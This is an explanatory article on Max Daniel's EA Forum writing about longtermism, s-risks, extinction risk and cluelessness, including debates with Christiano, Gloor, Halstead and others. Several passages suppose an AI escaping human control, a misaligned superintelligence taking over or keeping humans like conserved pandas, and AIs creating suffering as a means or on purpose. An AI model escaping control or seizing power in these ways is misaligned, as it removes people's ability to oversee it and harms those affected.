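# Max Daniel's EA Forum writing on longtermism and cause prioritization

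## Who Max Daniel is and what he has written

Max Daniel is a grantmaker and former researcher in effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find what helps others most, and then try to do it. Since 2017 he has written on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site, about cause prioritization, which means comparing problems to decide which should get the next unit of money or work. Much of this writing concerns longtermism, a family of views that the distant future should weigh heavily in that comparison. He has not published a single long statement of his position on the Forum, so readers have to piece it together from a conference talk, a few posts, a page of short entries and some long comments under other people's posts.

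### Career

Daniel has a master's degree in mathematics from Heidelberg University. According to his Forum profile, his first jobs in the effective altruism movement were with the Effective Altruism Foundation. There he ran the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a research group that worked on preventing suffering on an enormous scale and is now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. He still sits on the group's board, although he does not endorse its suffering-focused ethics, which gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods.

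He then joined the first cohort of the Research Scholars Programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and later became one of the programme's project managers. He also chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that support the movement itself. He worked for the philosopher William MacAskill as Chief of Staff on *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book that argues for longtermism to a general audience.

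In November 2022 Daniel moved to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist projects. An earlier staff page, Open Philanthropy's *Max Daniel*, lists him as a Senior Program Associate on the team that built up the field working on global catastrophic risks. He later became Chief of Staff, the job listed in Forethought's *Max Daniel*, his profile at a research organisation he chairs. Open Philanthropy then renamed itself Coefficient Giving, a change that Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* dates to November.

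Copies of Daniel's Forum profile from 2026 list different jobs for him. GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the Forum, lists him as Coefficient Giving's Chief of Staff. On the Forum itself, he says he is on the Short Timelines Special Projects team, and Coefficient Giving's current staff page, *Max Daniel*, lists him as a Senior Program Officer on that team. The mirror is evidently out of date, but it pairs his old title with the funder's new name, so he probably switched teams after the rebrand.

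Claire Zabel leads the team. According to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*, the team finds and carries out new projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI (TAI) arrives soon. TAI means AI whose effects are at least as consequential as those of the Industrial Revolution. Daniel's presence on the team is slightly surprising, because he once put the chance of TAI this century at about 20 percent.

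### The writings

Between June 2017 and August 2022, Daniel published eleven posts of his own on the Forum. Three of them announce decisions of the Infrastructure Fund. Others are only loosely related to cause prioritization, such as a long review of the literature on allocating funding at random (November 2018) and a question about what major insights longtermist research had produced since 2015 (August 2020). His more direct arguments about what to work on are mostly elsewhere, particularly in his quick takes, the Forum's name for short, informal entries (formerly "shortform").

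The pieces that matter most for his views on longtermism and cause prioritization are these:

- **2 June 2017.** *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, the transcript of a talk Daniel gave at an effective altruism conference in Boston. A written version, Daniel's *S-risks* (2017), is on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website. The Center revised one passage of it in June 2019.
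- **6 to 8 October 2019.** Comments under a post in which Pablo (2019), in *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, shared a draft paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. Daniel replies mainly to a commenter named Halstead, who doubted that people are as ignorant of the long-run effects of their actions as Mogensen thought.
- **13 December 2019 onwards.** The quick takes page, with entries on AI risk, AI governance, talent, economic progress and the spread of impact between projects.
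- **6 July 2020.** A further comment under *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, on how much his view depends on technical questions about probability.
- **31 May 2021.** *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA: some differences*, which began as a quick take. Progress studies is a movement of writers who want to understand and sustain economic and scientific progress.
- **28 June 2023.** A reply to the commenter Vasco Grilo, who had asked whether Daniel still believed what he wrote in October 2019.

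The written version of the talk is safer to quote than the transcript, which contains transcription errors (such as "Boston" for the philosopher Nick Bostrom) and lacks some of the written version's qualifications.

### How to read them

Few of Daniel's quick takes began as Forum posts, and he usually opens with a note in square brackets on where the text came from. He wrote his summary of his views on AI risk for an application and posted it some weeks later. The comparison with progress studies comes from an email conversation, and a short argument about self-improving AI comes from a comment in a Google document. He introduces his thoughts on AI governance as excerpts from an email discussion, out of order and "not a coherent text", so a gap between two excerpts doesn't necessarily mean that his argument is missing a step.

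Daniel begins one entry by saying that he is trying out a kind of reasoning he does not find plausible. He then argues that if humanity removed every threat to its future, later generations would lose something of value, because a success that could not have failed is less of an achievement. He ends with a list of reasons to reject this reasoning, but someone quoting from the middle of the piece could easily present the argument as his view.

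In other notes, Daniel records a change of mind. In 2020 he argued that the timing of the World Health Organization's decision to call COVID-19 a pandemic gave people no reason to trust informed amateurs over experts, because the declaration had major legal consequences and so wasn't meant mainly as a forecast. After a commenter doubted those consequences, Daniel looked into it and added that his premise was probably wrong. He still held his conclusion because the organisation had declared an international health emergency well before, on 30 January, and he thought that step mattered more. He left the original text in place alongside the correction.

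In the summary of his views on AI risk, Daniel writes that he is generally giving his "impressions" rather than his "beliefs". An impression is what someone thinks before adjusting for other people's views, and a belief in this sense, often called an all-things-considered belief, is what they think afterward. For example, suppose a forecaster studies the evidence for some event and puts its chance at 20 percent, then learns that several colleagues she respects put it at 60 percent. She might still report 20 percent as her impression but bet as if the chance were 40 percent.

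Reporting impressions is useful because people who have already adjusted their views towards each other's can seem to agree independently when their agreement may come from only one or two judgements. A newcomer who averages their numbers will then count the same evidence many times. The habit is common on the Forum. In the thread under Pablo's post, another commenter, MichaelA, uses almost the same disclaimer before criticising the philosophers' account. Because Daniel labels his AI estimates as impressions, they may not be the figures he would have acted on. In the same entry, he describes himself as less confident than the typical longtermist, so adjusting for others' views would presumably have led him to take AI more seriously.

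Daniel's profile has a standing notice that he posts in a personal capacity unless he states otherwise, and he repeats this at the start of the June 2023 reply, written when he already worked for Open Philanthropy. He gave the 2017 talk, however, as the representative of FRI. In it he refers to the institute's work as "what we are doing", and near the end he invites others to join it. That doesn't make the arguments worse, but the talk presents an organisation's case for its own priority, so it shouldn't count as evidence of what Daniel thinks today.

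### Cause prioritization and strong longtermism

A donor deciding whether to give the next thousand dollars to malaria nets or pandemic preparedness faces a question of cause prioritization, which is broader than choosing between two charities that both hand out nets. In the 2017 talk, Daniel uses criteria common among effective altruists: how bad a problem is, how likely it is if it lies in the future, how tractable it is (how much extra work would reduce it), and how neglected it is.

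In a research proposal that he later posted among his quick takes, Daniel argues that the better the best options are relative to a random one, the more worthwhile it is to look for them. He therefore thinks it matters a great deal whether impact is "heavy-tailed", which roughly means that a few extreme cases account for much of the total. Daniel's material on this includes a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord from a large data set on health programmes. If a funder spread money equally over all the programmes, the top 20 percent would produce 80 percent of the benefit, so a dollar in the top fifth does on average sixteen times as much good as a dollar in the rest.

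But Daniel thought the slogan "impact is heavy-tailed" was too vague to guide anyone. Applied to talent, it could mean that Einstein, in hindsight, did far more for physics than 90 percent of the people alive in his day. It could also mean that an observer in 1900 should already have expected much more from Einstein than from a random physics graduate student. A funder in 1900 could have used only the second claim. People or projects may turn out to differ enormously in impact even when nobody could have picked the winners in advance, and in that case months of careful comparison would have helped very little.

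Strong longtermism is a claim about what to count in these comparisons. It says that the value of our actions today depends mainly on their effects on the very long-term future. On this view, most of a vaccination campaign's value comes from whatever it changes over the coming centuries and beyond, and only a small part comes from the lives it saves in the next ten years, though those lives matter as much as any others.

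Daniel derives strong longtermism from a more basic aim, which is to make the lives of as many moral patients as possible go as well as possible, no matter where or when they live. (A moral patient is any being whose interests count morally, which can include animals.) He adds that this conclusion depends on how the world happens to be, and that "it could have been otherwise". Someone with the same values who knew that all life would end next year would have no reason to be a longtermist. So one can reject strong longtermism without caring less about future people, for instance by denying that our actions have large effects on them.

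### Extinction risk, existential risk and s-risk

Longtermists disagree about which bad futures to worry about, and three terms describe the options. The simplest is extinction risk, the risk that humanity dies out, for example in a pandemic that kills everyone.

Existential risk is broader than extinction risk. Daniel's talk uses Bostrom's definition, which covers outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the standard case, but in his comparison of longtermism with progress studies, Daniel also gives the example of permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets far beyond its present condition. In 2017 he complained that people in the movement sometimes equated existential risk with extinction risk.

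An s-risk, or suffering risk, is the risk of events that cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale. Daniel explains the idea by retelling an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. In it, Greta is a digital copy of a human mind, and her owner wants her to run a smart home. When she refuses, a technician speeds up time for her, so that she goes through months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Daniel points out that this is not yet an s-risk, because Greta is the only victim. It would become one if the same thing happened to a vast population of such minds across the universe.

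He places these cases on a chart from Bostrom. One axis is scope, the number of individuals affected, and the other is severity, how bad the outcome is for each of them. A fatal car crash is severe but affects only a few people. Daniel thinks the life of a hen in a battery cage is so bad that it would be better not to bring the hen into existence, so he places factory farming as more severe than the car crash. Extinction affects all future generations and takes away everything of value to them. An s-risk is at the far end of both axes, with suffering about as bad as in factory farming, or worse, and many more victims. The talk's title calls s-risks the worst existential risks, which follows from this definition and doesn't depend on how likely they are.

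The written version of the talk uses two standards for "cosmic", which can give different results. In the body, the suffering from an s-risk would have to vastly exceed all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. A note at the top compares it instead with the suffering we should expect in the future. If civilisation spread through the galaxy, even a low rate of misery might add up to more suffering than in all of Earth's history. A further disaster could then meet the historical standard while adding little to the suffering already expected.

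Some s-risks may not be existential risks, although Daniel introduces s-risks as a subclass of them. The written version, revised in 2019, describes a future in which a quarter of the universe is full of suffering and three quarters are full of happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this as humanity reaching its full potential, so for them it would be an s-risk but not an existential risk. According to the passage, preventing the suffering in that quarter would be valuable on all plausible moral views. These views may differ on how much it matters compared with securing the happiness in the other three quarters.

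## Whether to put preventing suffering or preventing extinction first

### The argument of the 2017 talk

In the talk, Daniel asks whether preventing s-risks could be the best use of some people's time and money. Preventing them would clearly do some good on any plausible moral view, but that isn't enough to make it the best use. He rejects the argument that we should prevent s-risks because they are the worst risks, since "worst" here refers only to scope and severity. If an s-risk had no chance of happening, or if nobody could do anything about it, working on it would be pointless however terrible it was. So the case for prioritizing s-risks has to rest on how likely, tractable and neglected they are.

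Daniel claims that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), which many in his audience already worried about. He admits that s-risks sounded too speculative to him when he first heard of them. But psychologists have found that people judge an event's probability partly by how easily an example comes to mind, so they tend to underestimate the probability of unprecedented events. This is a good reason to distrust the impression that s-risks are too speculative, though it doesn't show that they are likely, because most of the unprecedented events that people can describe never happen.

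He then points to two technologies that could make s-risks possible. One is artificial sentience, the capacity of something other than a biological animal, such as a computer program, to have experiences and suffer. He says that few views in the philosophy of mind rule it out in principle, and that researchers have drawn up a roadmap for whole brain emulation, a computer simulation that does everything a human brain does. When a questioner asked why anyone should care about a simulated brain, Daniel described replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, a process in which it is hard to say at which chip the person would stop mattering. The other technology is superintelligent AI, which could provide other abilities an s-risk would need, such as settling space.

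Daniel thinks a universe full of suffering could come about without anyone wanting it, even if it seems a very specific outcome. He agrees that anyone is very unlikely to want it, but he thinks that possibility accounts for only a small part of the danger. People might create sentient programs that cannot communicate, and never notice the programs' suffering. Or an AI might cause suffering as a means to something else. His example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. In the usual story, it turns the Earth into paperclips and humanity dies out. Daniel adds in his written version that it might also simulate sentient beings to learn about paperclip production, or create worker programs that learn through something like pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate.

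Suffering could also come from conflict, when competing agents do things that none of them values in itself, as countries do in most wars. The *Black Mirror* story is a small-scale example, since the technician doesn't value Greta's suffering and only wants her to obey.

Daniel says the worry about s-risks comes from scientific theories and knowledge of the world, so their probability need not be negligible. He contrasts this with Pascal's wager, which holds that hell is so bad that people should guard against it however unlikely it is. He puts the burden of proof on people who worry about existential risk from AI but not about s-risks, because s-risks require no technology beyond what those people already consider.

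That goes too far, because every further condition lowers the probability even if it involves no new technology. Suppose that if an AI escapes human control, there is an even chance that sentient programs are possible, then an even chance that the AI has a use for them, and then an even chance that it runs them in vast numbers and in misery. The s-risk is then one eighth as likely as the loss of control. If the chance at each step is one in five, it is less than one hundredth as likely. Some routes to an s-risk don't require an AI to escape control, which makes an s-risk more likely, but Daniel gives no numbers for weighing these considerations.

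Daniel claims only that preventing s-risks is "at least minimally tractable", mainly because some technical AI safety and AI policy work already does it by accident. Stronger international cooperation might help by preventing arms races, and wider moral concern might protect sentient programs. He thinks nobody yet understands very well what works best, so he recommends more research, which was a large part of what FRI did. He answers the worry that the subject is too strange to attract funding by saying that most people had ridiculed or misunderstood the idea of extinction from AI ten years earlier, but by 2017 Bill Gates was endorsing a book about it. On neglectedness, he knew of no other effective altruist organisation with s-risks as its mission.

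These points lead Daniel to focus on AI. An asteroid or a pandemic could kill everyone, but neither seems likely to produce a future much worse than extinction. Disaster shelters might help people survive, but to a first approximation they don't change how good or bad the future is if people survive. Work on AI can affect both survival and the quality of the future, though it doesn't always serve both aims. Daniel imagines making a superintelligent AI shut down by default after 1,000 years. This would do little to prevent extinction but would stop a long-lasting s-risk.

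The moral assumptions Daniel needs depend on how much he is trying to show. To think that s-risks deserve some attention, one only has to believe that suffering is bad and that enough of it can be worse than not existing. A questioner doubted the second assumption, since a being might want to go on living even if its experiences were mostly bad. Daniel thought people would often have prudential reasons to respect that wish, but he asked the audience whether they would prefer an hour of sleep or an hour of torture. Most people would choose sleep, so an experience can be worse than none. But the example doesn't show how much happiness would outweigh the torture, and people who disagree about that will often disagree about whether to put s-risks first.

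### Objections on LessWrong

On 20 June 2017 Kaj Sotala posted a link to the written version on LessWrong, a discussion site that shares many readers with the EA Forum. The site's topic page, *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*, lists the post. In the thread, Daniel replied to a reader who complained of having to scroll a long way to find out what an s-risk was. He added a paragraph with a definition at the top of the written version, which is probably why it has two standards for "cosmic". Other people answered the substantive objections.

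A commenter called cousin_it was so impressed that he asked why everyone shouldn't work on s-risks. He reasoned that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered that s-risks were perhaps 100 times less likely than extinction, and that the available ways of preventing them were perhaps ten times less effective. On those guesses, an s-risk would have to be about 1,000 times worse than extinction to deserve equal effort. A million is well above that, but Christiano thought the figure was a mistake about averages.

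To see the mistake, suppose the worst possible future contains a million units of disvalue. There is a 75 percent chance that the best possible future contains only one unit of value, and a 25 percent chance that future minds could feel happiness as intense as any suffering, in which case the best future contains a million units. The average of the two ratios of disvalue to value is about 750,000 to one. But the expected value of the best future is about 250,000 units, so the worst future is only about four times as bad as the best one is good. Christiano put the chance that good experiences could be produced as efficiently as bad ones at more than 25 percent. His figures therefore favour preventing extinction by a wide margin, though all of them are guesses.

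Commenters then discussed whether happiness and suffering are comparable in this way. David Althaus, who had written a 2016 paper on s-risks with Lukas Gloor, argued that a very good future needs many conditions to hold at once, while any of several failures could produce a terrible one. Wei Dai doubted a similar claim by cousin_it, because something can be harder to achieve without being less valuable once achieved.

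Carl Shulman gave an evolutionary explanation of why pain seems easier to produce than pleasure. Evolution made shortcuts to pleasure hard to find because animals would exploit them, but it had no such reason to hide shortcuts to pain, which animals don't seek. Shulman thought that someone with full control over a nervous system could create pleasures intense enough to balance the worst pains. cousin_it replied by asking whether people today would value the pleasure of minds designed that way, which might seem very inhuman. Shulman's argument makes it risky to extrapolate from present-day pain and pleasure, but it doesn't answer cousin_it's question.

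Christiano also argued against the intuition behind suffering-focused ethics. Many creatures prefer to go on living even at the risk of extreme pain, and suffering-focused thinkers tend to dismiss this preference as a product of evolution. But evolution also produced the horror of intense pain, so if an evolutionary origin discredits the preference, it should discredit the horror too.

Wei Dai advised keeping civilisation going until people understand ethics better, and letting them decide then. Christiano agreed that even modest moral uncertainty could justify waiting. But he said the argument fails for anyone committed to a suffering-focused view, who would expect more civilisations to mean more suffering. Wei Dai thought it just as plausible that civilisations that hate suffering would reduce it overall.

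Moral uncertainty can also support work on s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* argues that nearly all moral views favour preventing severe suffering but disagree about what is good, so preventing it is a relatively safe bet for someone unsure which view is right. The guide's reply to arguments like Wei Dai's is that survival doesn't guarantee careful reflection. Civilisation might spread through space before people have thought through its values, and the resulting settlements would be too far apart to coordinate.

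The guide and Daniel's talk also differ on how likely s-risks are. Center on Long-Term Risk writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, which is closer to Christiano's position in 2017. The guide also gives more attention to deliberate harm than the talk does, listing vengeful rulers and AIs that create suffering on purpose among the main causes. Gloor had already said in the LessWrong thread that he was confident in putting s-risks first only for people who think reducing suffering matters much more than promoting happiness.

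Christiano proposed a compromise, which Sotala immediately accepted. Everyone would spend a little time on s-risks and take the easy opportunities to reduce them, while suffering-focused altruists would do fewer things that might endanger humanity's survival.

### Whether preventing extinction is good in expectation

If *p* is the chance that humanity avoids extinction, *v* is the average value of the futures in which it does, and extinction counts as zero, then the expected value of the future is *p* × *v*. Suppose *p* is 80 percent and *v* is 30, on a scale where the best future scores 100. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.3 to the expected value, and raising the average quality of surviving futures by one point adds 0.8. If *v* is −30 instead, the extra percentage point of survival lowers the expected value by 0.3, but the improvement in quality still adds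 0.8. Donors who disagree about whether *v* is positive or negative will therefore disagree about funding pandemic shelters, but they can agree on funding work that improves the futures in which people survive.

Gloor argues that *v* is probably negative on what he calls downside-focused views, which in practice prioritise making bad outcomes less likely over making good ones more likely. Most of the suffering that concerns people with these views would come from settling space, which humanity could not do if it died out. However, he thinks a pandemic or nuclear war that destroyed civilisation would be at least 80 percent likely to delay space settlement rather than prevent it, and the survivors might rebuild with worse values. Preventing such catastrophes could therefore also reduce s-risks, but he tentatively concludes that this benefit is too small to make preventing extinction from causes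 other than AI a promising way to reduce suffering.

He makes an exception for AI because a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human values, would probably settle space in humanity's place. Preventing that outcome looks good whether one cares more about suffering or flourishing. The dispute over extinction therefore matters less to someone choosing between AI safety projects than to someone comparing AI safety with pandemic preparedness.

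Gloor also gives a rough estimate that a person would put preventing suffering ahead of preventing extinction only if they gave extreme suffering about 100 times, or perhaps 1,000 times, as much weight as extreme happiness. Someone who counted suffering as twice as important would still put survival first. The threshold depends on how good he expects the future to be, and he warns against trusting such numbers much.

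Brauner and Grosse-Holz take the other side in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. In Anthony DiGiovanni's summary, they argue that humanity's descendants would tend to hold values that people today would endorse on reflection, and would have the technology to act on them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also give reasons that a suffering-focused reader could accept. Another species might settle space and treat sentient beings worse than humans would, and humanity's descendants might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. Either possibility means that extinction shouldn't be assigned a value of zero. Efforts to prevent extinction also often reduce smaller catastrophes and encourage global coordination.

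DiGiovanni accepts that preventing extinction looks good if suffering weighs little more than happiness, but questions that assumption. If we simply add up happiness and subtract suffering, a world of very happy people can rank below one with a larger number of people in pure misery, as long as the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. It is a serious problem, but the alternatives have problems too. If no amount of happiness could outweigh suffering, enough pinpricks spread over enough people might count against an otherwise perfect world. DiGiovanni would avoid this by saying that only sufficiently intense suffering is impossible to outweigh, but that requires a sharp line somewhere on the scale of pain.

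DiGiovanni's empirical doubts are harder to dismiss. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to bring less human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was about to expand enormously. People would find sentient programs even stranger than farm animals, so the same thing could happen again. People can become kinder to each other while causing far more suffering overall, though one precedent doesn't establish that the average future would be bad.

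Neither Gloor nor DiGiovanni recommends trying to cause extinction. DiGiovanni thinks such attempts would discredit efforts to reduce suffering and might lead to catastrophes that leave survivors in a worse state. Both want altruists with different values to cooperate, and both favour projects that look good from several moral positions.

In 2025, participants in the EA Forum's Existential Choices Debate Week took up the choice again, comparing reducing extinction risk with making the future better by other means. The *Discussion Thread* defines the question as where the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two would do the most good. It defines "our" extinction as that of all intelligent life originating on Earth, including digital minds. Under that definition, an AI takeover that kills every human might not count as extinction if the AIs are the right kind of successors.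 One participant objected that the two options were less distinct than people thought, which fits Gloor's remarks about catastrophes that civilisation survives.

Forethought, which Daniel chairs, has since challenged Maxipok, the rule that longtermists should simply maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* traces the rule to an assumption that nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible. If so, *v* hardly varies among the futures that avoid catastrophe, and only the chance of reaching them matters. Forethought rejects this assumption and thinks values, institutions and the distribution of power could become fixed this century, so people today might improve the long-term future by influencing which ones last.

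*Beyond Existential Risk* uses the same possibility to answer the objection that every other effect of present actions will fade away over time. It also describes an existential catastrophe without extinction, in which a misaligned AI takes over and creates a nearly worthless future but keeps humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas.

These arguments support one part of the 2017 talk, Daniel's closing point that it is a mistake to see only extinction or utopia ahead. He compared the future to a long drive towards a horizon that ranges from a terrible thunderstorm to a beautiful summer day. But Forethought's argument supports improving futures in general, including making good ones much better, and gives no special priority to preventing suffering.

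### Daniel's change of view

Daniel rejects the suffering-focused ethics of FRI, the group he represented in 2017, in his Forum profile, but he does not appear to have explained on the Forum why or when he came to reject it. He may never have fully held the view. In the written version of the talk, he attributes suffering-focused ethics to FRI as an organisation and says he doesn't expect to have convinced everyone in the audience to focus on s-risks.

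Later writings give some idea of the timing. In October 2019 Daniel listed reducing extinction risk among the few kinds of action he considered good in expectation. This is hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with a strongly suffering-focused view. In one of his quick takes, he states his aim as making as many lives as possible go as well as possible, which also gives suffering no special priority. But this aim doesn't settle whether creating new happy lives is good, and in another quick take he calls population ethics, the study of such questions, "notoriously counterintuitive".

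Daniel's staying on the Center on Long-Term Risk's board is compatible with these views. Someone can think happiness and suffering matter equally and still want s-risks studied, because few people study them and because his own moral view might be wrong. Daniel hasn't said that these are his reasons.

### Whether a perfectly safe future would lose something

Daniel has also considered a reason unrelated to suffering for leaving some extinction risk in place. His quick take *Would some moral/virtue intuitions prefer small but non-zero x-risk?* discusses the idea that complete safety would make survival less of an achievement, though he does not find the idea plausible.

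A commenter who had recently become a parent replied that a child loses little when someone keeps her from dying. She can still achieve a great deal by "ascending to new heights", even if her parents have "sealed off the depths". Likewise, great art or scientific discovery would still be difficult in a civilisation that could not die out. The commenter added that someone has to remove the risk, so leaving it for later generations only changes who gets the credit.

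A 1 percent risk of extinction also takes away 1 percent of the expected value of everything that would have followed. To make up for that, the added achievement would have to be worth slightly more than 1 percent of humanity's whole future. If the danger returned every century, the loss would be far greater, because a civilisation facing a 1 percent risk each century has only about a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 centuries. The reply to the commenter begins by accepting the objections: "Thanks, this all makes sense to me." The arithmetic assumes that the future is good on average, so it would not persuade someone who shares Gloor's doubts about that. But such a person would hardly worry about lost achievements.

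## Which actions can be expected to improve the long-run future

### From strong longtermism to cluelessness

Daniel's strong longtermism depends on facts about our world as well as on his impartial values. His quick take doesn't list these facts, but he mentions some in his comments under his post *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* (2021). He thinks that civilisation could last for billions of years, that everyone might well die this century, and that people can significantly improve the odds.

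In the same quick take, Daniel says that the indirect long-run effects of our actions are extremely hard to predict and don't cancel out in expectation. So evidence that an action does good in the short term generally isn't a decisive reason to think it's good overall, and he doubts that anything else could be decisive. A person can therefore accept strong longtermism and still not know what to do.

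The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls this problem complex cluelessness. She contrasts it with a simpler kind. Helping an old lady across the road might somehow lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might refusing to help her, and neither story is more plausible than the other. The two possibilities cancel out, so we can ignore them. Greaves thinks a choice between actions A and B is harder when it meets three conditions:

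1. We have some reasons to think that A's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than B's.
2. We have some reasons to think the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves and Mogensen both explore the idea that someone in this position should have a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Mogensen combines this with the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value according to every function in the set. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen (2020) concludes that no compelling decision theory supports effective altruists' usual priorities while taking seriously both the long term and our uncertainty about it.

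### A malaria donation

Suppose a donor can save one child's life through the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, or give the same money to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. The surviving child adds to the population, unless the parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population may speed up economic growth, which speeds up technological progress. Faster progress might bring engineered pandemics sooner, or defences against them.

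Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AMF donation either lowers or raises the risk of extinction by one in 100 trillion, and that 10 quadrillion people will live if humanity survives. The indirect effect is then 100 lives saved or lost in expectation, compared with the one life saved directly. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the Make-A-Wish donation saves nobody and has no effect on extinction risk.

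If *p* is the probability that AMF's indirect effect is good, the donation's expected value in lives is 1 + 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 200*p* − 99. AMF is the better choice if *p* is above 49.5 percent. But if the evidence is consistent with any value of *p* from 40 to 60 percent, the expected value could be anywhere from −19 to +21 lives. The life saved directly shifts that range by only one life, so the range still includes zero and the maximality rule permits either donation.

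An obvious reply is that the donor should settle on a best estimate of *p* and act on it. Lewis (2023) reports in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that Greaves calls this the "sceptical response" and allows that it may be correct, while Mogensen calls it naive.

### The exchange with Halstead

Halstead made a version of this reply in October 2019, under Pablo's post. He thought credences, or degrees of belief, should be sharp, meaning that a person has one probability for each claim. He recommended a paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, whose argument uses two bets. Bet A loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and bet B does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But if a person's probability for the claim ranges from 10 to 90 percent, each bet has a positive expected value at one end of the range and a negative one at the other. Under maximality,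 she may then refuse both bets, one after the other, and miss out on the certain $5.

Another commenter, Michael St Jules, suggested applying the rule to whole sequences of choices. A plan to refuse both bets is then impermissible, because taking both is better whatever the probability. This helps someone who plans ahead, but a person who has already refused the first bet is still permitted to refuse the second. St Jules accepts this on the grounds that only future prospects should matter to her.

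Daniel agreed that sharp credences had strong arguments behind them. In July 2020 he thought it slightly more likely than not that he would accept them if he looked into the question, but he didn't expect this to change his view of how important cluelessness is. The malaria example suggests why. A donor with a sharp credence should give to AMF if it is 50 percent and to Make-A-Wish if it is 49 percent, but has little reason to trust the answer in either case.

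MichaelA objected to the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness. He pointed out that helping the old lady might inspire onlookers to be kinder, and that there is no equally plausible story in which they become crueller. Some of them might then donate to charities that increase the population, which might increase extinction risk. So even this case seems to meet Greaves's conditions for complex cluelessness. He concluded that uncertainty comes in degrees and that people should use expected value in all cases, with caution. In practice, he would ignore such far-fetched stories because thinking them all through would paralyse anyone. This is a good objection to treating complex cluelessness as a separate category, but another commenter, Charlotte, noted that someone already worried about cluelessness could take it to mean that the problem is everywhere.

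Halstead also argued that cluelessness would make ordinary self-interest impossible. If he couldn't know the long-run effects of his choices, he would have no reason not to wander blindly into the road outside his hotel. One of Daniel's two answers was to accept that we may be clueless about our lifetime wellbeing, since people avoid traffic just because they prefer not to be hit by a car. Pablo replied that many present preferences are about the future. Daniel conceded this and made a more modest claim, that preferences about the near future, such as wanting to meet a friend tonight, are enough to justify everyday actions.

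His other answer was that we aren't nearly as clueless about our own lives, which Halstead found more plausible. We can quit a job we come to dislike, but we can do nothing if a drowning child we save grows up to be a dictator. Our lives are also short, and most distant events don't affect them in any systematic way.

Daniel thought the most important difference between impartial goodness and one's own welfare might be that "impartial goodness is freaking weird". It depends on population, growth, farmed animals, extinction and perhaps things nobody has thought of. A small effect on any of these could outweigh everything else. His deliberately silly example of an overlooked consideration was the suffering of electrons. Hard questions about one's own welfare are more like whether a daily can of Coke Zero shortens one's life, which is uncertain but not hopeless to answer.

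Halstead had also asked why doubts about AMF should apply to very different organisations, such as the Clean Air Task Force. Daniel answered that a great many actions slightly change the pace of technological growth, and thereby the risk of extinction. Halstead withdrew the objection, though he still thought a rational person's credences would depend heavily on the facts of each case. He had earlier pointed out that economists know how to rank conflicting studies of how saving lives affects fertility. That would help with the first step of the malaria example, but the later steps would be just as uncertain.

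### Symbolic value

Daniel concluded from this that consequentialism alone gives no valid argument for donating to AMF instead of Make-A-Wish. Halstead found the comparison odd, because people don't usually justify AMF by its long-term effects. Daniel replied that many longtermists donate to AMF, and that effective altruist organisations seem to endorse both longtermism and the recommendation to prefer AMF. He also allowed that people might instead be so sure AMF is better that they reject any theory that can't explain why.

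He didn't conclude that giving to AMF is a mistake. In a text he quoted in the thread under Pablo's post, he argues that donating 10 percent of one's income to recommended charities is valuable almost entirely for "symbolic" and indirect reasons, such as signalling and maintaining a community's norms. He compares it to environmentalists switching off the lights when they leave a room. This saves too little electricity to matter much, but the norm may attract followers or make a Green party leader's commitments more credible in coalition talks. On this view, effective altruists who mock such gestures for achieving little misunderstand both the environmentalists and themselves.

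Stefan Schubert asked whether these benefits would survive if everyone knew about them, since giving for symbolic reasons might look hypocritical. Daniel agreed that this wasn't obvious. Schubert added that communities can change their norms, so they could attach symbolic value to whatever does the most direct good.

Another difficulty is that symbolic benefits are consequences too. A norm of giving may strengthen the movement, but someone who is clueless about AMF's effects needs a reason to think that a stronger movement is good for the long-run future. Daniel called the value of such norms "a messy empirical question", though he thought there were relatively good reasons to believe that several of them had helped.

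In 2021, Daniel described his behaviour as a kind of bargain between impartial consequentialism and more personal attitudes, such as indignation. He endorsed donating to AMF and helping friends as part of the personal side.

### The two exceptions

Daniel thought that, despite concerns about cluelessness, people are justified in believing that avoiding human extinction and acquiring resources for longtermist goals have positive expected value. He added that it would be "a serious epistemic error" to treat either claim as obvious.

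Mogensen questioned whether efforts to prevent extinction work. Nobody can observe their ultimate results, so the case for them rests on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record in areas where people can check them. People also dispute whether human survival is good on average. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that forecasts in many fields become unreliable within decades, so we may know nothing at all about the net value of the future millions of years from now. If good and bad futures are equally likely, the future's expected value is zero, and preventing extinction is worth only the lives of the people who would otherwise die.

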